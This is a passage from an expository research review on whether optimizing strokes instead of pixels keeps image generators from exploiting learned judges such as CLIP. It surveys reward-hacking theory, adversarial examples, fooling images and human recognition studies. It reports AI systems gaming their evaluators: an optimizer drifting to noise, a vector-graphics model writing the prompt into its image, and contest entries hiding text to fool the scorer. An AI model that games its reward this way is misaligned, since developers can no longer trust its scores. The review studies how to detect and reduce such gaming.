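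Comparing fewer policies can give a more useful guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best policy under that proxy and a reference policy. If the optimized policy earns more proxy reward than the reference, its true reward is at least as high as the reference's. This is much weaker than safety across all policies, but it covers the comparison a developer is most likely to care about.

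### Errors in the environment

An optimizer can also exploit a faulty model of its environment, as Nakano's agents did when they relied on strokes that the real painting program could not make. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues to this case. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models of an environment will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Unlike in the reward case, a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists.

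The paper does show that shorter plans leave less room for errors to build up. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any action. The two models cannot then rank a pair of policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, provided that

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

where γ sets how much later rewards count, and the left side is roughly the number of steps that matter. With 10 steps, the bound on ε is about 100δ. With 100 steps it is 10,000δ. This suggests a reason to prefer drawings with few strokes, but the guarantee is of little use for a learned renderer. It measures δ by the probabilities of exact outcomes, so a renderer that always draws a slightly wrong canvas counts as completely wrong.

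### Penalties and tools

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimize a reward function must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or by controlling the optimization. One way to control the optimization is to penalize the policy for drifting from a baseline, as is common in language-model training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a penalty based on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, compared with the baseline.

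The cat example shows how such a penalty differs from removing outputs. Suppose the baseline produces the poor drawing 60% of the time, the good drawing 30%, the word 9% and the noise 1%. Its average true score is 0.53. With the usual penalty for language models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{J(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the output's baseline probability, J(y) is its judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.2, the average true score rises to 0.59. At β = 0.02, the optimizer produces noise 57% of the time, and the average falls to 0.09. A moderate penalty helps a little because the baseline seldom produces noise or words. It never comes close to the 0.9 from removing exactly the right outputs, but it also doesn't require anyone to know which outputs those are.

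Adding actions could make matters worse if developers cannot evaluate the new possibilities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a formal model of this for agents that use tools. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluator scores only some of them. Each tool adds at least one aspect, and so does a fixed share α of the possible pairs of tools, because one tool's output may be a poor input for another. With T tools, the number of aspects is at least

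$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

If α is 0.5, five tools create at least 10 aspects to evaluate, and twenty tools create at least 115. An evaluator that covers one aspect per tool would cover at most half of them with five tools and at most about 17% with twenty. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero whenever evaluation resources grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

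This is a good reason to expect more blind spots as the set of tools grows, but Wang and Huang's claim that hacking must then get worse is less well supported. In their equations, the agent weights every aspect in the same proportions as its designer does, then adds extra weight to the aspects that earn reward. If the evaluator covered nothing, the extra weight would disappear and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted, so distortion does not always increase as coverage falls. The model also counts the aspects separately, whereas one check on the final result might cover many interactions between tools.

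### The geometry of small changes

A geometric argument links exploitation more directly to the number of values an optimizer controls. A linear judge scores an image by a weighted sum of its d pixel values, with weights w. If the length of the optimizer's change to the image (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) can be at most ε, the best change points in the direction of w and raises the score by ε‖w‖.

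Now confine the change to a random subspace with m dimensions, meaning the combinations of m randomly chosen patterns. The optimizer can use only the part of w that lies in this subspace. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all d dimensions, so the subspace captures about m/d of it. Taking the square root gives the new maximum gain:

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert P_S w\rVert \approx \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\; \lVert w\rVert$$

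where $P_S w$ is the part of w in the subspace. Equivalently, the change must be √(d/m) times longer to achieve the same gain. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this with upper and lower bounds. The table applies their result to the 3,328 values of a typical CLIPDraw drawing and the 24 of Nara and Matsui's three curves, out of the 150,528 in a 224-by-224 colour image.

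| Values the optimizer controls | Gain from a change of equal length | Extra length needed for an equal gain | Range with at least 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,328 | 15% | 6.7 times | 6.5 to 6.9 times |
| 24 | 1.3% | 79 times | 57 to 137 times |

The formula also predicted the behaviour of real networks well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers on random subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The average length needed to change a label was never more than 10% above the prediction. CLIPDraw's 3,328 values are about 2.2% of the total, within the range tested, but the 24 values are far below it.

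Fawzi and colleagues draw a pessimistic lesson from the formula. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times longer, but adversarial changes to photographs are so small that people might still not notice the longer one. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites an attack on images of about 150,000 values that succeeded more than 98% of the time and altered as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values, half as many as a CLIPDraw drawing has.

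The protection is stronger when the limit applies to each colour value instead of to the total length of the change. Each value then adds its own small gain to a linear judge's score, so an optimizer that controls m of the d values gets only m/d of the full gain. By this formula, matching the full gain would require changes 45 times larger with 3,328 values and 6,272 times larger with 24. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confirmed the pattern by attacking an ImageNet classifier on 10,000 images. The attacks became much less successful only when they controlled fewer than about 10% of the values.

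### Why strokes break the assumptions

These calculations suggest that strokes should make small adversarial changes considerably harder. But strokes differ from small changes in a random subspace, and most of the differences weaken the argument.

The size of the allowed changes matters most. CLIPDraw starts with random curves on a white canvas, and the drawing doesn't have to resemble an original image. A black stroke on white moves a colour value through its whole range, about 32 times the common limit of 8/255 for adversarial examples. The formula gives the extra length that a restricted optimizer needs, but nothing penalizes extra length here. With a linear judge and no limits on pixel values, an optimizer could reach any score by moving along a single dimension, unless that dimension was exactly perpendicular to w. Nara and Matsui's curves have only 24 values but still fool classifiers,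 because they can cover part of the photograph in solid black.

Strokes also don't change an image in random directions. Dohmatob and colleagues show that how easily an optimizer can fool a judge within a subspace depends on how well the subspace lines up with the judge's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the gradient lies entirely within the subspace, the restriction doesn't hinder the optimizer at first. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, small changes don't raise the score, even with thousands of dimensions. Attackers can exploit this by choosing their subspace, for example by using only smooth, low-frequency patterns. Strokes produce edges and outlines, and judges trained on pictures of objects presumably respond more strongly to these than to random patterns. The better alignment may help the optimizer draw recognizable shapes, but it may equally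 help it find exploits.

Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. By adding these words to a photograph at different intensities, they made a network label it "pineapple". Each word was readable by itself, but people could not see the combined change. CLIPDraw has similar freedom, since it can set the opacity of each stroke and layer hundreds of them.

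Strokes are also nonlinear. In a subspace, the average of two possible changes is always another possible change. But the average of two drawings with 20 black lines each is generally a picture with 40 grey lines, which an optimizer limited to 20 black lines cannot make. The pixels that change when a control point moves also depend on where the stroke already is, so an optimizer with 24 values can reach many more directions during a search than 24 fixed patterns would allow. The judge is not linear over such large changes either. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved decision boundaries, but the curvature they can allow shrinks in proportion to m/d and is tiny for 24 values.

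The starting point matters because meaningless images with high scores are so common. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until CLIP's similarity to a caption reached 0.6, about twice the typical score of a matching photograph. Plain noise already scores about 0.25 with a vague caption. They estimated that the resulting images differed substantially in over 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for photographs of one kind of scene. A caption of random letters gave a similar result.

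Direct pixel optimization can reach almost any image in this enormous region. Stroke drawings make up a much smaller part of the space of images, and the judge would be hard to exploit with them if few fell in the region, or if the only ones that did were recognizable pictures. We cannot tell whether this is true from the number of strokes or control points alone, because it also depends on which images the strokes can form and how the judge scores them.

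## Do strokes give less adversarial images than pixels under the same judge?

The most direct test is to compare pictures made by adjusting pixels with pictures made by adjusting strokes, using the same judge for both. When Frans and colleagues did this with CLIP, strokes produced recognizable drawings, while pixels produced only textures. However, both optimizers used augmentation, and without it the stroke drawings made no sense to people either.

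### How CLIPDraw makes a drawing

CLIPDraw begins with random curves and adjusts them round by round, using DiffVG's gradients. In each round, it makes several copies of the drawing, tilts each copy at random, crops it at random and stretches the crop back to full size. It then adds up the copies' CLIP similarities to the prompt. With a minus sign in front, so that lower is better, the total is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{d=1}^{D} \cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(T),\, f_{\text{image}}(A_d(R(\theta)))\big)$$

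where T is the prompt, θ is the list of stroke settings, R is the renderer, $A_d$ is the random distortion of copy d, and D is the number of copies. After each small adjustment to lower L, the next round begins with new distortions. In one run, the curves first gathered into star shapes, which later grew into a large spaceship.

### Strokes and pixels under CLIP

Frans and colleagues compared four methods in 2021 and added a fifth in the version published in 2022. Each method used 250 steps of gradient descent to raise CLIP's score for the same prompts. Standard CLIPDraw used 256 curves and eight augmented copies of the drawing. The pixel version adjusted the colour values of a 224-by-224 image and was otherwise identical, including the augmentation. A third used curves without augmentation. The other two searched the images that a pretrained generator can produce, one using BigGAN and the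 other VQGAN.

Judging the pictures by eye, Frans and colleagues found CLIPDraw's drawings recognizable, while the pixel version made interesting textures but failed to compose colours and shapes. The generators made sharp images, usually of a single object. Curves optimized without augmentation scored high during the search but looked like nonsense to people. The examples in most of the 2021 paper are hand-picked, but those in this comparison are not, which makes the comparison somewhat more trustworthy.

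The comparison covers strokes with and without augmentation, but pixels only with it. The pixel images were unrecognizable even with augmentation, and so were the stroke images without it. Freiberger and colleagues later tried roughly the missing combination, using a larger version of CLIP, and got their unrecognizable image for ten painting titles. So both strokes and pixels led to nonsense without augmentation, and nobody measured which was worse.

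The 2022 version also reports scores. Each entry below is an average over ten runs, with every finished picture scored on 64 augmented copies.

| Prompt | Strokes | Pixels | BigGAN | VQGAN | Strokes, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drawing of a cat | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.240 |
| A painting of a sunset | 0.390 | 0.215 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.325 |
| Underwater | 0.413 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.358 | 0.247 |
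| Sheep wearing a top hat | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.215 |
| A 3D rendering of a temple | 0.467 | 0.385 | 0.311 | 0.430 | 0.240 |
| Watercolor of a firetruck | 0.507 | 0.385 | 0.318 | 0.457 | 0.233 |
| Third Eye | 0.436 | 0.385 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.251 |

The last column is good evidence of exploitation. These drawings scored high during the search, but a slight tilt or crop lowered their scores.

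The pixel column is doubtful because five of the seven prompts have the same entry, 0.385 with a standard deviation of 0.009. Five different prompts are unlikely to give the same average and spread, so this looks like a copying error. At face value, strokes scored higher than pixels on five prompts, tied on one and scored slightly lower on one.

Even then, the less meaningful pictures usually had lower scores, which is not quite what exploitation would predict. Every finished stroke drawing is also a grid of pixels, so the pixel optimizer could in principle have reached the same image and the same score. It evidently stopped well short of the best score it could have reached, so some of the difference between the drawings and the textures may come from a search that was unfinished or stuck.

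The textures still seem to be overrated, since a score of 0.385 is above the 0.3 or so that CLIP typically gives a well-matched image and caption. But the stroke drawings also score above 0.3, and the firetruck reaches 0.507. Strokes made the pictures recognizable but did not bring CLIP's scores back into the usual range.

### More strokes or simpler ones

Frans and colleagues drew the Eiffel Tower with a range of stroke counts and did not see the drawings become more adversarial as strokes were added, as they should if fewer adjustable numbers left less to exploit. With 16 strokes, the tower was a few straight lines. With 32 and 64, it began to look three-dimensional, with a square base and triangular scaffolding. Higher counts added detail, background colours and complex lighting. They regard a low count as a further constraint, because 16 strokes can hardly produce texture, but its visible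 effect was less detail. All the drawings used augmentation, and the evidence is a set of pictures of one subject, with no scores or ratings.

Tian and Ha found a less regular effect when they varied the number of transparent triangles. They used 10, 25, 50 or 200 triangles and ran an evolution strategy for 2,000 steps to raise CLIP's score. They also averaged the score over random crops, put random noise behind the triangles, and capped each triangle's opacity at 0.1. When the goal was to copy a given picture, extra triangles always improved the copy. With CLIP as the judge, results were good up to 50 triangles but mixed at 200, which gave a better picture of Google's headquarters but a poor one for "A picture of Tokyo".

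An optimizer with 200 triangles can make 150 of them fully transparent, so the best score it could reach is at least as high as with 50. The picture of Tokyo is therefore poor either because the search failed to find a good arrangement or because it found one that CLIP overrated. Tian and Ha suspect that so many overlapping triangles are hard to arrange, which would be a search failure. They show only the pictures, without the CLIP scores needed to tell which explanation is right.

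The search method also affected the pictures when the shapes and the judge stayed the same. Tian and Ha adjusted 200 triangles by gradient descent and by evolution. Both methods produced pictures that fitted the prompts, but Tian and Ha found the evolved ones clearer, with sharper boundaries between objects. They describe their gradient version as working only reasonably well, so a better one might have produced equally clear pictures.

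In *CLIPDraw++*, Mathur, Marjit and colleagues (2023) restrict the form of the shapes instead of their number. They argue that free curves can bend into far more forms than a sketch needs, so they start from straight lines, semicircles and circles with two to four control points each. They also argue that once there are enough shapes to depict the prompt, the objective gives any extra ones no purpose, and these may stay on the canvas as meaningless marks. To push every shape to contribute, the program removes a random subset at each step, adjusts the rest, and then puts the removed shapes back.

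They report better sketches than CLIPDraw's. But their program also places the first shapes where an image generator's attention to the prompt is strongest and starts them faint, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to simpler shapes. A mark that has no effect on the score is clutter rather than exploitation, because it makes the drawing worse without fooling the judge.

### Evolving pixels, shapes and patterns

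An inadequate search may explain why pixels did badly in the CLIPDraw comparison, but it doesn't fit the results of Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021) in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*. They evolved pictures to match a title, usually with a judge that works like CLIP and was trained on 1.8 billion captioned images. Their algorithm scores two pictures from a population, replaces the lower-scoring one with a slightly altered copy of the other, and repeats this 100,000 times.

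Fernando and colleagues tried many ways of describing a picture. Smooth closed Bézier shapes filled with colour worked very well, while coloured geometric shapes and tangram-like pieces on a grid worked less well. Individual pixels worked worst, because they allowed "extremely adversarial examples" that scored highly and looked nothing like the title. Since these pixel images reached high scores, this supports the case for strokes more directly than CLIPDraw's table does. But the ranking is an informal report from early in an art project, with no scores or human ratings.

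They then applied a random change of perspective to each image every time they scored it. This limited the problem with pixels, so they did the same for every other kind of picture from then on, including the attractive ones they made later, mostly from lines and curves.

Fernando and colleagues also describe exploitation developing during a run for the title "scream", made before they added the random perspective. The score kept rising while the picture looked less and less like a scream.

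Another of their tests suggests that a recognizable drawing can still get part of its score by exploiting the judge. They removed marks from a picture evolved for the title "apple" to find which ones the score depended on. It depended on the stem and the red top, but also on two purple marks on the left with no obvious connection to an apple. A person asked to name the picture might well say "apple" without noticing that those marks contributed to the score.

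Nguyen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of pixels with a more regular kind of image. In their ImageNet experiments, smooth patterns reached higher confidence than separately evolved pixels, but the pixels were also much harder to search with evolution. This difference in search difficulty disappeared when they ran the same comparison on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Both kinds of image reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the researchers could not recognize digits in either.

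The patterned images contained more strokes and other regular features. Those the network classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Images optimized for ImageNet categories also had recognizable features, such as the blue of water and the orange of the animal for "starfish", and red stitching on white for "baseball". Once people knew the label, they could often see why the network had assigned it. The coarser, more regular images still exploited the network, but in ways that were easier to explain.

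Many of the patterned images repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the repetition had helped raise it. An optimizer limited to pen strokes could repeat an element just as easily, because a person can draw the same mark 50 times.

White and Nakano hoped that using more than one network would prevent this. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes a test of several networks without strokes. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three ImageNet networks of different designs. After 4,000 generations, they had fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 categories with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network. The median over all categories was 65.2%. For comparison, one of these designs had a median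 confidence of 60.3% on real test photographs. Using several networks made the search harder, but it was clearly not enough by itself to prevent fooling images.

Retraining the judge reduced fooling much more for the ImageNet network than for the digit network. When Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images to the ImageNet network and retrained it, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. After 15 rounds of the same treatment, the digit network still had a median confidence of 99.15% in the last round's images.

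They also got more recognizable images from pixels by slightly blurring the picture at every step of gradient ascent and shrinking its values towards the average image. With the strongest blurring, many categories never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer. A pixel optimizer therefore doesn't have to produce static, and a fair comparison with strokes would include this kind of smoothing.

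### Limiting the search to realistic pictures

An image generator restricts an optimizer differently than strokes do. It turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and its training makes most of those pictures look like photographs. If exploitation depended on noise and odd textures, searching only among a generator's pictures should prevent it.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, restricting the optimizer did not stop it from finding a picture that CLIP overrated. The optimizer could change only the inputs to BigGAN, and it started from a dog and optimized for the caption "A photo of a cat". It raised CLIP's score while changing little except the dog's colours. When they started from the same dog but optimized the average score over augmented copies, the dog soon turned into a white cat. Ordinary CLIP's score rose by a similar amount in both runs. BigGAN could therefore produce a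 cat, but the plain score did not favour it over the slightly recoloured dog.

Freiberger and colleagues started from an existing picture and limited how far each colour value could move from its original. The resulting image scored between 0.45 and 0.49 with each of the ten painting titles. Their unrestricted pixel image scored higher, at 0.54 or 0.55, but the paintings scored far lower, at no more than 0.33. Both searches used gradients, so this comparison is fairer than the one with their gradient-free attack. The method failed when the limit was too tight, so they had to allow larger changes than attackers normally use.

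A generator can also exclude pictures people want. In the CLIPDraw comparison, BigGAN had the lowest score of the four augmented methods on six of the seven prompts. Frans and colleagues say BigGAN fails on prompts unlike its training photographs. Strokes exclude fewer pictures, since a person can draw almost anything with them.

### Editing existing pictures

Song, Shao and colleagues tested shapes against pixels on a task where the optimizer starts from a photograph. Song, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *CLIPVG*, trace the photograph into coloured shapes and then adjust the shapes to fit a prompt. Instead of CLIP's plain similarity, they use a loss that compares two changes:

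$$L = 1 - \cos(\Delta I,\, \Delta T)$$

ΔI is the difference between CLIP's vectors for the edited and original images, and ΔT is the difference between its vectors for the prompt and the word "photo". The loss is lowest when ΔI and ΔT point in the same direction.

For one portrait and the prompt "Doctor Strange", they compared their shape-based program with CLIPstyler, which works on pixels. They ran both with small, medium and large random crops and with none, so the test includes a version of the combination missing from the CLIPDraw comparison. With small and medium crops, both methods put patches of the character's red and blue costume in the wrong places. With large crops, their program changed the hair and face to suit the prompt. Without crops it still did so, but less accurately and with blurry details. With large crops or none, CLIPstyler changed little except skin colour and local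 texture.

The shapes did better, but the pixel method failed because it hardly changed the picture, not because it turned it into nonsense. Song and colleagues conclude that its search was stuck. The shapes also worked without augmentation, unlike CLIPDraw's curves. This may be because the shapes started as a tracing of a real face, while CLIPDraw starts with scattered curves.

They also asked 38 people to rank results for 20 combinations of image and prompt. On average, people ranked the shape-based pictures above those from CLIPstyler and Disco Diffusion, which uses an image generator, for both fit to the prompt and quality. The shape-based pictures also had the highest average CLIP scores, so the judge and the people agreed in this case. But the three systems differ in much more than their use of shapes or pixels, so we can't tell from the rankings how much the shapes contributed.

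Style transfer, the task of repainting a photograph in the style of a given painting, provides a closer match between the two optimizers and better numbers. *Rethinking Style Transfer* (Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues, 2021) adapted an established pixel method to adjust brushstrokes instead. Both versions use the same two losses from a pretrained image network. One compares the new picture's features with the photograph's, and the other compares the correlations among the new picture's features with those among the painting's.

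| Measure | Pixels | Brushstrokes | Genuine paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network names the intended artist | 39% | 59% | 69% |
| People take a cropped detail for a real painting | 14% | 27% | not measured |

The separate network is a held-out judge. The second row comes from ten people, who each looked at more than 200 sets of four details and picked the ones they thought were real.

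In the brushstroke version, Kotovenko and colleagues optimize the strokes and then run the original pixel method on the result to blend the strokes and add texture, so the numbers compare pixels alone with strokes followed by pixels. The photograph also determines what the picture should show, which leaves the optimizer less room to produce nonsense than a sentence alone would.

They attribute the improvement mainly to easier search. To move a mark, a pixel optimizer has to fade it out in one place and bring it out in another, whereas a stroke has a position that the optimizer can change directly. This could also explain why CLIPDraw's pixel version scored below the strokes even though better images were available to it. Meleti and Huang (2026), in *Parameterized Brushstroke Style Transfer*, also report that brushstrokes look better than pixels on this task.

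### Newer judges

The classifiers and image-text models in these comparisons are designs from 2021 or earlier. No published test appears to run a pixel optimizer and a stroke optimizer against the same judge from 2025 or 2026. Recent work mostly trains language models to write vector graphics code, which describes a drawing as a list of shapes, and doesn't test pixel optimizers.

Optimizers can still exploit learned judges in that setting. *RULER* (2026) reports that using CLIP or a model of aesthetic quality as the reward leads to reward hacking. It replaces them with a vision-language model that checks each drawing against six requirements written for its prompt. These scores agree much better with human judgments. Training raised them from 0.432 to 0.693 on illustrations and from 0.395 to 0.683 on icons. Because the training rewarded these scores, the rise does not by itself show that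 people would prefer the new drawings.

Other systems exploited their judges by adding text. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), a model learned to write the prompt into the picture. *SVG Diffusion*, by the developer clarkkev, describes a public contest for vector drawings in which four of the top five entries attacked the scoring. Two hid text in their drawings, and the other two optimized directly for the aesthetic score.

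## Can people and other judges recognize what the optimizer draws?

Most comparisons of strokes with pixels rely on the researchers' own impressions of the pictures. A few studies showed stroke drawings to other people, whose success at recognizing them ranged from no better than guessing to 99%. Every program in these studies drew with lines or curves, so that restriction can't explain the range. Much of it comes from differences in the judge and in the optimizer's other goals, and some comes from how the researchers asked the question.

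### Drawings that only the networks could read

The lowest scores come from a guessing game between two networks. In the game that Mihai and Hare designed, one network (the sender) sees a photograph and draws it with 20 straight black lines. The other (the receiver) sees the drawing and a set of photographs, and has to pick the photograph that the sender saw. The receiver gives each photograph a score, and training lowers the loss

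$$l_{\text{game}} = \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\; 1 - x_y + x_j)$$

where $x_y$ is the score of the right photograph and $x_j$ is the score of a wrong one. The loss reaches zero when the right photograph beats every other by at least 1. Both networks learn from it, so the judge trains alongside the program that draws.

The receiver picked the right photograph out of ten every time. Six people then took the receiver's place, each playing 30 games in each of five versions. In this version they were right 8.3% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. They also couldn't tell what kind of thing the drawing showed. They picked a photograph of the right class, such as any ship when the answer was a ship, 15.0% of the time. Guessing would give about 19%, because some of the wrong photographs belonged to the same class as the right one.

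Feedback helped little. A second group of six people, who learned the right answer after each game, got 25 of 180 answers right (13.9%), compared with the first group's 15. Mihai and Hare report a p-value below 0.0001 for this improvement, which looks far too low for a difference of ten answers. They add that 30 games may be too few for anyone to learn the code.

This differs from fooling a classifier, because the drawings carried information that let the receiver identify the photographs correctly. But anyone who wanted readable drawings would still get a perfect score for pictures that mean nothing to people. The type of mark had little effect on the networks' success. When Mihai and Hare replaced the lines with ten dots, the receiver still picked the right photograph out of 100 in 75% of games. In the same 100-photograph game, allowing more lines made the drawings look more interpretable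 to the researchers but slightly lowered the receiver's success rate.

Training a judge alongside the optimizer doesn't always have this effect. SPIRAL's discriminator was trained to tell its agent's images from real ones, which tends to close loopholes. The receiver was trained to cooperate with the sender, which can open new ones.

Freezing the judge prevents a private code of this kind, but the optimizer can still exploit the judge's existing errors. Akten and Grierson's pen program drew noise for "meerkat" when it worked with a frozen classifier. With a much simpler classifier of handwritten digits, the same program drew a clearly readable 3.

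The simple classifier computes each digit's score as a weighted sum of the pixels, so a drawing scores high for "3" only if its ink falls roughly where ink falls in handwritten 3s. Deep networks tolerate shifts, rotations and noise. Akten and Grierson attribute the meaningless drawings to this tolerance and to the lack of unnatural images in the training data. Their simple classifier got about 90% of test digits right and their deep digit network 99.2%, so accuracy on ordinary examples did not reliably indicate which judge would resist exploitation.

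The comparison is loose, however, because a 3, unlike a meerkat, is a single pen line, and the published noise drawings all come from the animal classifier. Nguyen and colleagues did get unrecognizable digits from a deep digit network, which suggests that the subject doesn't fully explain why the drawings are unrecognizable. Akten and Grierson also relied on their own judgment of the drawings and ran no recognition test. They noticed that the classifier's next four guesses for the meerkat drawing were all small, catlike animals, so a classifier can evidently give sensible runner-up guesses for a drawing that looks like noise.

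### Tying the drawing to a photograph

Mihai and Hare made their drawings much more readable by adding a second goal, which they call a perceptual loss. It passes the drawing and the photograph through a frozen image network and compares the network's responses layer by layer:

$$l_{\text{perceptual}} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert \hat{S}^{(l)}_{hw} - \hat{P}^{(l)}_{hw} \right\rVert_2^2$$

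Here $\hat{S}^{(l)}_{hw}$ and $\hat{P}^{(l)}_{hw}$ are the responses to the sketch and the photograph at one position in layer $l$, scaled to unit length. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ is its weight. With this loss and the same 20 lines, people picked the right photograph 38.3% of the time and the right class 55.6% of the time. The receiver's success fell only from 100% to 93.3%.

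The perceptual loss is also a learned measure, so a sender could in principle exploit it too. It is probably harder to exploit than a single score because the drawing has to match the photograph at many positions in several layers. Earlier research also found that losses of this kind predict how similar two images look to people.

When the loss used only the frozen network's first or second block of layers, the drawings were unrecognizable. Using later blocks gave them more structure. The drawings also followed objects' outlines better when the network had been trained on photographs with altered textures, which pushes a network to rely on shape.

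In another test, Mihai and Hare made the sender's drawings resemble one fixed picture of a dog while the networks played the game with photographs of faces. The networks still communicated, using drawings that looked like dogs. So a drawing can resemble something familiar without people being able to read its message. The extra goal helps people understand a drawing only if it makes the drawing resemble the right subject.

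A follow-up paper, *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication* (Mihai and Hare, 2021), tested which networks and losses work best. It replaced the original ImageNet network with CLIP's image network and tried an augmented loss like CLIPDraw's, which raises the similarity between the photograph and four augmented copies of the drawing. The last column of the table shows how often CLIP chose the right class name for the drawing from ten options.

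| Frozen network | Added loss | Receiver right | People right | People right on class | CLIP right on class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet | perceptual | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet | augmented | 86.7% | 34% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| CLIP | none | 93.3% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP | perceptual | 96.7% | 45.3% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
| CLIP | augmented | 96.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% | 96.6% |

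CLIP's richer training made no difference by itself, since people scored 5.6% when the game was the only goal. It gave the best drawings in the study when combined with the augmented loss. The versions with CLIP also used a larger drawing network and bigger images, which may account for some of the gain. The exact percentages are uncertain because only about six people were tested per version, but the gap between versions with and without an added loss is too large to be chance.

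The best recognition rates also come from sketches tied to a photograph. *CLIPasso* (Vinker, Pajouheshgar and colleagues, 2022) turns a photograph into a sketch by adjusting thin black curves until a frozen CLIP model responds similarly to both. Its loss compares CLIP's final vectors, which capture what the picture shows, and the responses of two middle layers, which preserve pose and structure.

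They also gave CLIPDraw a photograph as its target instead of a sentence and limited it to the same 16 black strokes. Parts of the subject were recognizable in its drawings, but the overall structure was lost. Both programs used augmentation and had CLIP as the judge, so CLIPasso's advantage must come from the middle layers and from how it chooses starting points. It places the first strokes on the important parts of the photograph and keeps the best of three attempts.

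### Several judges instead of one

White created the drawings without copying a photograph, using a random search in which six ImageNet networks scored every candidate. White then printed the result in ink, photographed the print, and tested the photograph on those six networks and seven others. All 13 gave the tick print a high score for "tick". Printing probably also filters out patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

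The seven extra networks are a weaker check than they seem, because they learned from the same photographs as the first six. White's better check used a commercial Google image service whose training data are unknown. White trained networks on photographs of eyes and faces and used them to make a print, which the service labelled "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This result is impressive, but it comes from a single print.

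White showed twelve students four pairs of drawings, told them that both drawings in a pair represented the same type of object, and asked them to match the pairs to the words chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish. All twelve students matched every pair correctly. A student who assigned the words at random would do that once in 24 tries, so they were clearly not guessing. But the matching was easier because the words name very different objects, two drawings give more clues than one, and anyone who recognized three pairs could work out the fourth.

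White also chose which works to show and doesn't report how many attempts failed. The tick print, which got the strongest scores from the networks, was not in the survey. The prints show that the method can produce drawings people recognize, at least with a hint, but we don't know how often it does.

Kim gives more systematic evidence about the effect of the number of judges. Kim trained groups of networks to play the drawing game among themselves, then tested each sender with held-out judges, which were receivers from separately trained groups. For handwritten digits, the held-out receivers succeeded in 22.9% of games with senders that had trained with only one receiver, and in 89.8% of games with senders from groups of 256. Guessing would succeed in 10%. For small colour photographs, the success rate rose from 15.7% with senders trained with one receiver to 46.0% with senders from groups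 of 64. Members of those groups succeeded with one another in about 60% of games.

Training one sender with many receivers helped much less. This might seem to count against White's method, which also sets one drawing program against several judges. But Kim's receivers were learning too, so a single sender could in effect teach all of them its own code. White's networks were frozen and couldn't adapt to the drawings.

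Larger groups also drew pictures closer to reference sketches designed to resemble the photographs. Even so, Kim describes the drawings as highly abstract to the human eye and did not test whether people could recognize them. Networks that were not trained together can evidently interpret a drawing the same way even when its subject is far from obvious to a person.

### How the question changes the recognition rate

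The 99% came from a fairly easy test. Vinker and colleagues asked 121 people to identify sketches of five familiar animals, each made by CLIPasso or one of two other programs. For each sketch, people chose from the right name, four wrong names and "None". In a second task, they picked the source photograph from several photographs of the same animal.

| Strokes in the sketch | Right animal | Right photograph |
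|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 72% |
| 8 | 87% | 95% |
| 16 | 97.9% | 96% |
| 32 | 99.3% | 97% |

When sketches had four strokes, people picked the right photograph twice as often as they identified the right animal. The pose and outline were apparently enough to match a sketch to its photograph even when people could not tell what the sketch showed. Picking a photograph, as people also did in Mihai and Hare's game, is therefore a different skill from recognizing a drawing with nothing to compare it to.

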